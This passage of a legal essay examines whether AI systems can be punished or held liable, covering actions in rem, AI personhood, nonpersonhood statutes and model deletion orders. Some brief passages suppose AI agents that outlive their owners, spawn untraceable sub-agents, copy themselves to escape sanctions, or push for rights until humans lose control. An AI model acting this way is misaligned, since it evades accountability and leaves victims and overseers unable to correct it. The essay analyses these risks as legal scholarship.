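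People who believed in retribution or deterrence were more inclined to punish the machine, but those who thought a machine could reform were not. This suggests that people don't simply want the machine fixed and call that punishment. The study doesn't show whether punishing the manufacturer would have satisfied people just as well. Participants held the manufacturer and the other humans involved responsible too, and Lima and colleagues suggest testing whether action against a manufacturer reduces the wish to punish its machine.

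Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025), in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, reviewed this research and warned of a "satisfaction gap", in which the law's treatment of an AI system leaves victims and the public dissatisfied. They think considered opinions may be a poor guide to how people react in the moment. In a 2004 experiment they describe, a computer program cheated people out of a fair share of some money. Many gave up part of their own reward so that the computer would get less, although they later acknowledged that money meant nothing to it.

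Ungless and colleagues also ask what punishing software would involve. Destroying a car that has run someone over looks like punishment, but deleting one copy of a program may not. If an AI system exists in several versions, a court would first have to decide which one to try. Their review contains no new data, and they say researchers still need to measure the size of the satisfaction gap.

### Absurd, confused or too costly

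Wilson calls putting animals and objects on trial an "absurd practice". In his view, the old punishments had less to do with the thing's guilt than with "the psyche of the punisher". One of his examples is the Persian king Xerxes, who had the Hellespont whipped after a storm destroyed his bridge.

Mulligan could accept all of this, including that the impulse comes from the punisher, because she thinks the treatment of robots should depend on what is good for people. Wilson's diagnosis becomes an objection only if acting on the impulse does victims no good, and the shark studies he relies on barely address that. He also overstates their findings. He writes that participants were "far more likely" to inflict pain on the shark that killed the girl, when the averages were 2.89 and 2.08. He concludes that a creature's mental capacities don't seem to matter to people who want to punish it. Goodwin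 and Benforado suspected that people punish sharks partly because they credit them with some sense of purpose, which is nearly the opposite.

Melissaris (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, criminal acts, criminal responsibility*, reports a common view that punishing robots would be confused, because they cannot form moral judgements, and risky, because it could undermine the rule of law. His own, more basic objection concerns whether a robot can act at all. Under criminal law, a court must establish that someone acted before it considers whether they had a guilty mind, and a man whose arm hits somebody during a spasm has not acted. Melissaris argues that an act requires conscious control and also imagination, by which he means the ability to picture what one is doing as part of a wider world.

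In his example, a technical fault makes a borrower named Betty look unemployed, so a computer wrongly predicts that she will miss her mortgage payments. The analyst who passes on the prediction knows that Betty exists and that the prediction could affect her. The computer has only its data, so it cannot mislead anyone about her. If this is right, the gardening robot did not act in the legal sense when it broke the windows, and responsibility for the damage goes back to its programmers or users.

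This is a good argument against convicting a robot of a crime, but a weaker one against Mulligan, who would give the tenant the robot whether or not it was guilty. The argument also depends on what machines can do, and Melissaris describes only the technology of his time. The claim that a computer has no picture of the world beyond its data is harder to defend now that AI systems plan and carry out long tasks.

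Abbott and Sarch take punishment more seriously than either of them. They begin with a program called Random Darknet Shopper. Two artists gave it $100 in bitcoin a week to spend in an online market, where it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The Swiss police seized it and later returned it with everything except the Ecstasy. The police could easily find the humans involved, but Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call Hard AI Crimes, where no identifiable person is criminally to blame. Two careful programmers might each write part of the software for a self-driving car, and the parts might interact so that the car deliberately hits people in striped shirts.

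The legal scholars Gabriel Hallevy and Ying Hu would allow a court to convict some machines in such cases, much as courts already convict corporations. Abbott and Sarch agree that a coherent theory could justify punishing an AI system, and that doing so might deter careless developers and express society's condemnation. They still reject the idea because it would require radical changes to the law, could confuse people about what AI is and might lead to pressure to give AI systems rights. They expect modest changes to criminal law, perhaps with wider civil liability, to bring much the same benefits with fewer drawbacks.

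That is a strong case against criminal punishment, but it only partly answers Mulligan. Abbott and Sarch define punishment strictly, as following a conviction for an offence. Giving a tenant the robot that broke the windows needs no conviction, so their objections might not apply to it. Ungless and colleagues add that condemnation has value for victims even if it achieves nothing else, but they also note a danger to victims, that a company may try to shift the blame onto its software. Air Canada tried something like this after its chatbot gave wrong advice. It lost, but a ceremony punishing the chatbot would have suited its argument.

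A more recent proposal, *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), imagines AI systems that are legal persons. If one seriously harmed someone, the authorities would quarantine it at once and then hold a trial, in which an agent would represent it. The burden of proof would be high because the court could order the system's permanent destruction. The trial would mainly protect the accused, an aim closer to Demosthenes' point about the Prytaneion than anything in Mulligan.

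### A ritual without pollution

The Athenians threw a stone over the border to remove religious pollution. Modern victims do not believe in such pollution, and without that belief, expelling a stone achieves nothing. Removing a dangerous robot protects people, though repairing it may protect them just as well.

The Athenian verdict is easier to transfer to machines than the expulsion, because it depends on trust in the court rather than a belief about contamination. Berman argues that animal trials gave a community a shared account of a senseless death, and this explanation could also apply to a death caused by an AI system. An official finding about what the machine did and why would give the victim's family some of what the Athenian court gave.

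But even a ritual with no religious content works only if people accept it. Mulligan points out that a duel could settle a quarrel after one round of shots in which nobody was hurt. This worked because the duellists and everyone they knew shared a code of honour. There is no such code for robots, and the participants in Lima and colleagues' study mostly doubted that punishing one would achieve retribution. People might come to accept a new ceremony over time, but most would be sceptical if a court introduced one tomorrow.

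Mulligan's best evidence is research showing that victims who tell their own story in court tend to feel better about the outcome, even though they often receive less money. A victim can have that benefit without a robot as the defendant. The tenant with the broken windows could speak at a hearing against the manufacturer, learn what went wrong and receive an apology.

To show that punishing the machine adds anything, researchers would need to compare victims who received money and a hearing of this kind with victims who received both and saw the robot destroyed. None of the studies described here made that comparison.

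## Whether the machine or the people behind it should be liable

In Mulligan's example, the tenant could count on the manufacturer or an insurer to pay for the broken windows, but victims of other AI systems may find nobody to sue, or only a company with no money. Some writers would therefore make the machine itself liable, so that a court could take its funds or shut it down. Their opponents think this would mostly help the people who built or deployed the machine avoid paying.

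### Suing the ship

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, describe an accountability gap, in which the victim of a harm can find no human or company to hold responsible, or none that it would be fair to blame. In their example, an AI agent earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If the agent then harms someone, the victim has no owner to sue. The agent may also run on open-source code with so many contributors that no single developer is to blame.

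They take their solution from the action in rem, a lawsuit against a thing, such as a ship, instead of against its owner. Suppose a ship damages a pier and its owner turns out to be a shell company in a country that ignores foreign courts. The pier's owner can ask the local court to arrest the ship, which then cannot leave port. The shipowner may then appear, contest the claim and put up money to free the ship. If nobody appears, the court can sell the ship or its cargo and pay the claimant from the proceeds. Ships could do enormous damage and their owners were hard to reach, which was reason enough to allow these lawsuits without believing that ships were conscious.

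Leibo and colleagues at Google DeepMind would let courts treat an ownerless AI agent in the same way, by seizing its money or "arresting" its software. The agent would become a legal person, meaning something that can hold rights or duties of its own under the law, such as a human being or a company. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that lawmakers can assign separately, so an agent could face sanctions without getting a vote.

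Leibo and colleagues object to a simpler rule that would require every AI system to have a human or corporate owner on record. They say that owners die or hide behind anonymous companies, and that even a known owner may escape liability by arguing that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. For agents that do have an owner, they borrow the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master gave a slave to do business with and that limited the master's liability to its value. An AI agent would similarly have to carry registered capital or insurance.

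Having money might also make an agent behave better. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, defend basic private-law rights for AI systems, partly because an agent that owns nothing has nothing to lose. This assumes that the agent wants to keep its money, which is plausible if it needs it to stay running. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, gave a similar reason for granting AI legal personality, according to Legal Futures' *Law Commission raises “radical” option of granting AI legal personality*. It also listed a reason against doing so, that developers might use AI systems as "liability shields".

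Leibo and colleagues argue for suing the agent without mentioning Athens, but their situation is close to the one Demosthenes described, in which the stone was known and the thrower was not. The results were very different, though, because a ship can be sold to pay the claimant, while an Athenian family got a verdict and, as far as any source records, no payment. The missing person in Athens was whoever threw the stone, who need not have owned it, whereas a claimant against a ship is looking for its owner. With an AI agent, the person who gave it the task and the company that owns it may both be missing.

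Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, deny that an action in rem holds the thing responsible. American courts have heard such actions, including *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* and a 1941 case against several dozen packages of "Mrs. Moffat's Shoo-Fly Powders for Drunkenness". In the first case, naming the casks as the defendant allowed the court to decide who could have them. Such a ruling binds everyone with an interest in the property, including people who never came to court.

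They are right about the wine, although the same footnote wrongly says that the deodand gave objects the status of legal subjects. English juries only set the object's value, which its owner then paid. Alexander and colleagues also don't oppose AI personhood in general. They argue that the law will become incoherent if it treats some advanced future systems as objects, for instance when people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

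Their point about the casks removes one reason for making an agent a legal person. If a court can seize a ship without treating it as a person, it can presumably freeze an agent's account and pay the victim from it without treating the agent as a person either. Leibo and colleagues would lose little by accepting this, since they care about whether a rule works rather than what an AI system really is.

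### Keeping people liable

A machine can pay damages only if it can own money, which requires a right to own property. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that almost any right granted to AI systems would lead to demands for more, until humans lost control. They are especially worried about companies run by an AI agent alone, which Delaware is considering allowing. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that President Javier Milei of Argentina has proposed something similar, called "non-human corporations". Companies already have many of the rights of people, including the right to spend money on elections. In *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”*, Hoel (2026) warns that an AI system running a company would get all of these rights at once.

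Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans control every AI system. They also want AI systems registered and their decisions readable in court, so that nobody can use one to avoid liability. Their prediction of a slippery slope is hard to test. Companies have owned property and defended lawsuits for centuries without getting the vote. Hoel answers that people find it much easier to see an AI system as human, and that an AI system can argue for its own rights.

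A more damaging objection, which holds whatever AI systems might demand, is that making them legal persons could limit what their victims can collect. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), treats AI personhood as a form of limited liability. Suppose a delivery company has 100 robots and $10 million. If one robot does $2 million of damage, the company can pay in full. If the same money were divided among the robots as separate legal persons, each with $100,000, the victim could collect only $100,000. Owners could easily split up their businesses this way because new AI entities cost almost nothing to create. They would not even need a separate entity for every robot, because Zucca finds that entities holding a few units each preserve most of the protection from liability.

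Zucca's second problem is that all 100 robots may run on the same model. Insurance works best when accidents happen independently, but one defect could make every robot fail on the same day. The developer can best prevent this, yet under current rules it bears only a small part of the loss. Zucca calculates that the developer would need to bear nearly all the losses that the robots' owners cannot pay. For comparison, a lender that packages loans and sells them to investors must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk.

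Insurance rules would not solve this, because they typically require only enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A shared defect that struck less often than that would barely affect how much capital the developer had to hold, so the developer would gain almost nothing by preventing it. Zucca would still allow AI entities limited liability if the law combined the liabilities of all entities under common control and made developers liable for defects in their models.

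This is a serious difficulty for Leibo and colleagues, because owners can defeat the requirement of a separate fund for each agent by creating more agents. They also assume some other set of rules already holds the makers of the underlying models to account, whereas Zucca sees the makers' liability as the central problem.

Keeping people liable does not require proof that a human intended the harm. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, point out that courts routinely infer intent from conduct or attribute one party's intent to another. They would treat an AI system as an agent without personhood and attribute its conduct to identifiable people.

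### The states that have said no

Some American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) examines the first two of these laws. Idaho's law of 2022 denies personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". The original bill said "animals" rather than "nonhuman animals" and made no exception for companies. Its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, soon introduced a version that protected the legal status of human beings and corporations. Utah's law of 2024 forbids any government body to grant or recognise personhood in a longer list that includes the weather and astronomical objects.

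The Idaho debate had little to do with liability for AI. Nichols warned legislators about an orangutan with legal rights and a planned robot brothel in Texas, and said the agriculture industry had brought the issue to her. *Legal Personhood of Potential People* quotes a later email in which she listed "individual accountability" among the reasons for the law.

Counts of these laws differ. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that at least nine states have introduced or enacted one, and lists North Dakota among those that have enacted a ban. But Liebman found that North Dakota's legislature removed the prohibition from its bill and passed only a general definition of "person". JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature passed a ban in April 2026, and AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026*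 (2026) reports that the governor signed it. Oklahoma's House approved another by 94 votes to 2. The bill's sponsor, quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*, said AI should have no more rights "than a hammer would".

These statutes block the proposal to make an agent a legal person, but they don't give victims anyone else to sue. If Alexander and colleagues are right that an action in rem does not make its target a person, the statutes may also leave courts free to seize an agent's assets. Because Idaho protects existing kinds of company, an AI system might still operate through one. A Kentucky proposal deals with liability more directly. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that it would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability.

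### Collars and wolves

Seán Boddy of Harvard Law School and colleagues look for a middle course in a different medieval source, the Charter of the Forest, an English law of 1217. Their article, which Legal Theory Blog's *Boddy et al. on a Charter of the AI Forest* (2026) summarises, compares AI agents to dogs and wolves. A Pomeranian is fairly safe and has an owner, while a wolf is dangerous and has none. The charter regulated dogs in the royal forests. Every third year, officials checked that owners had cut their dogs' claws to stop the dogs from chasing the king's deer. An owner who had not done so paid three shillings.

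Boddy and colleagues would give each owned agent a "digital collar" that identified its capabilities and the person responsible for it. An agent with no identifiable owner could become a corporation, but it would need assets or insurance before it could use the open network. Boddy and colleagues hope that such agents would choose to incorporate to get access.

Dog licensing may be a better model for AI than the trial of an object, because it deals with the danger before anyone gets hurt and usually leaves an owner to pay. It would work less well on the wolves, the agents that stay unregistered. An agent set up to commit fraud has little reason to register, and keeping it off the network would take cooperation from companies in many countries. England didn't rely on its wolves becoming tame, and in 1281 Edward I ordered a hunter to exterminate them in several western counties. Zucca's objection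 also applies to the incorporated agents, unless the law counts together all those that one person controls.

### How often is nobody responsible?

The case for suing the machine is strongest if victims often cannot find a responsible human. In Marginal Revolution's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents* (2026), which introduces an essay he wrote with Sonia Farrell Pearson, the economist Tyler Cowen says that people already set agents free on purpose. He adds that a creator may live in a country such as North Korea, beyond the reach of ordinary law. An agent may also start another agent, which starts a third, until nobody can connect the last one to the person who launched the first.

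In the best-known incidents, though, the company behind the machine is known. When autonomous AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI was both the creator and the user of the model, as Cowen notes. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a constitutional right to receive, and that product liability did not apply because it was offering a service. In May 2025 the judge accepted neither argument. The mother knew whom to sue, and the dispute was over whether the company could avoid liability.

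Even the agent that outlives its owner would probably belong to somebody, without that person knowing it, because a dead person's property normally passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. A shell company is also an owner, but it has no money to pay the victim. Compulsory insurance would help with that more than a new kind of defendant. A paper summarised by Oxford Law Blogs (2026) similarly expects gaps in liability to be narrow. It proposes filling them by imposing duties on companies as a whole, so that a victim need not trace the harm to one employee.

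On this evidence, AI agents with no responsible human behind them are possible but not yet typical. They could become typical as agents get cheaper and run for longer. It would still be odd to design the general rule around such cases when most victims can identify a company.

### Who loses when a model is deleted

A court can compensate a victim with money it takes from an AI agent, but not by deleting the agent. The existing practice closest to such deletion is algorithmic disgorgement, a legal order that a company delete a model or algorithm built from unlawfully obtained data.

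In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, settled a case against Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app. The Commission alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition in the app and had kept photos it had promised to delete when people closed their accounts. Everalbum had also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition technology for business clients. The order required it to delete the photos from closed accounts and every face-recognition model or algorithm it had developed with users' photos. Rohit Chopra, then a commissioner, said that the company had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception". The order did not include a fine.

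The Commission's order to delete the models was much closer to a penalty on the owner than to an Athenian expulsion. The Athenians expelled a stone because it had killed someone, whereas the Commission ordered the deletion because of what Everalbum had done to get its data, and to stop the company from profiting. The order did resemble an expulsion in that the offending thing disappeared and the victims received no money. In one respect it was harsher than a deodand, because Everalbum could not keep the models by paying their value.

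Deleting an AI agent would look more like the Athenian expulsion of objects if the agent had no owner. Nobody would lose property, and deletion would benefit only people the agent might otherwise have harmed later. A victim who needs money should prefer that the agent be sold, as ships are, because deletion destroys its value.

The value of the thing also limits what the victim can recover. A Roman owner who handed over an ox instead of paying damages (noxal surrender) gave up an expensive animal, but a company that could settle a claim by surrendering one copy of a program would lose almost nothing.

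### Which copy is the defendant?

A court could tell which ship it had arrested, but an AI agent facing a sanction might copy itself and carry on under a new name. Leibo and colleagues compare this with a "phoenix company", which closes to escape its debts and reopens as a new business. They suggest two ways to prevent it. One is to give each agent a permanent identity and a deposit that it forfeits for bad behaviour. The other is to define an agent by its place in an organisation, so that its supervisors and any agents it creates share some of the consequences.

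Both methods rely on the companies that run the underlying models to check an agent's registration and refuse service to an offender. Leibo and colleagues compare the result with medieval outlawry, in which a court withdrew the law's protection from a wrongdoer. These checks could work when the agent has to rent its model from a large company, but they would do little about an agent running on a downloaded model on someone's own computer.

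Copies are much less of a problem when the defendant is a company. The order against Everalbum covered every model built with the photos, however many copies there were, and the company faced penalties if it secretly kept one. If an AI agent has no owner, the court has nobody to threaten with penalties.

Which copy to act against also depends on what went wrong. If the fault is in the underlying model, every copy has it, and deleting the one that caused an accident would leave the others running. The developer is then the sensible defendant, because it can repair them all. If an agent went wrong because of its own history, a court could at least identify the right machine. Mulligan's gardening robot, for example, had learned to break windows while others of the same model had not.
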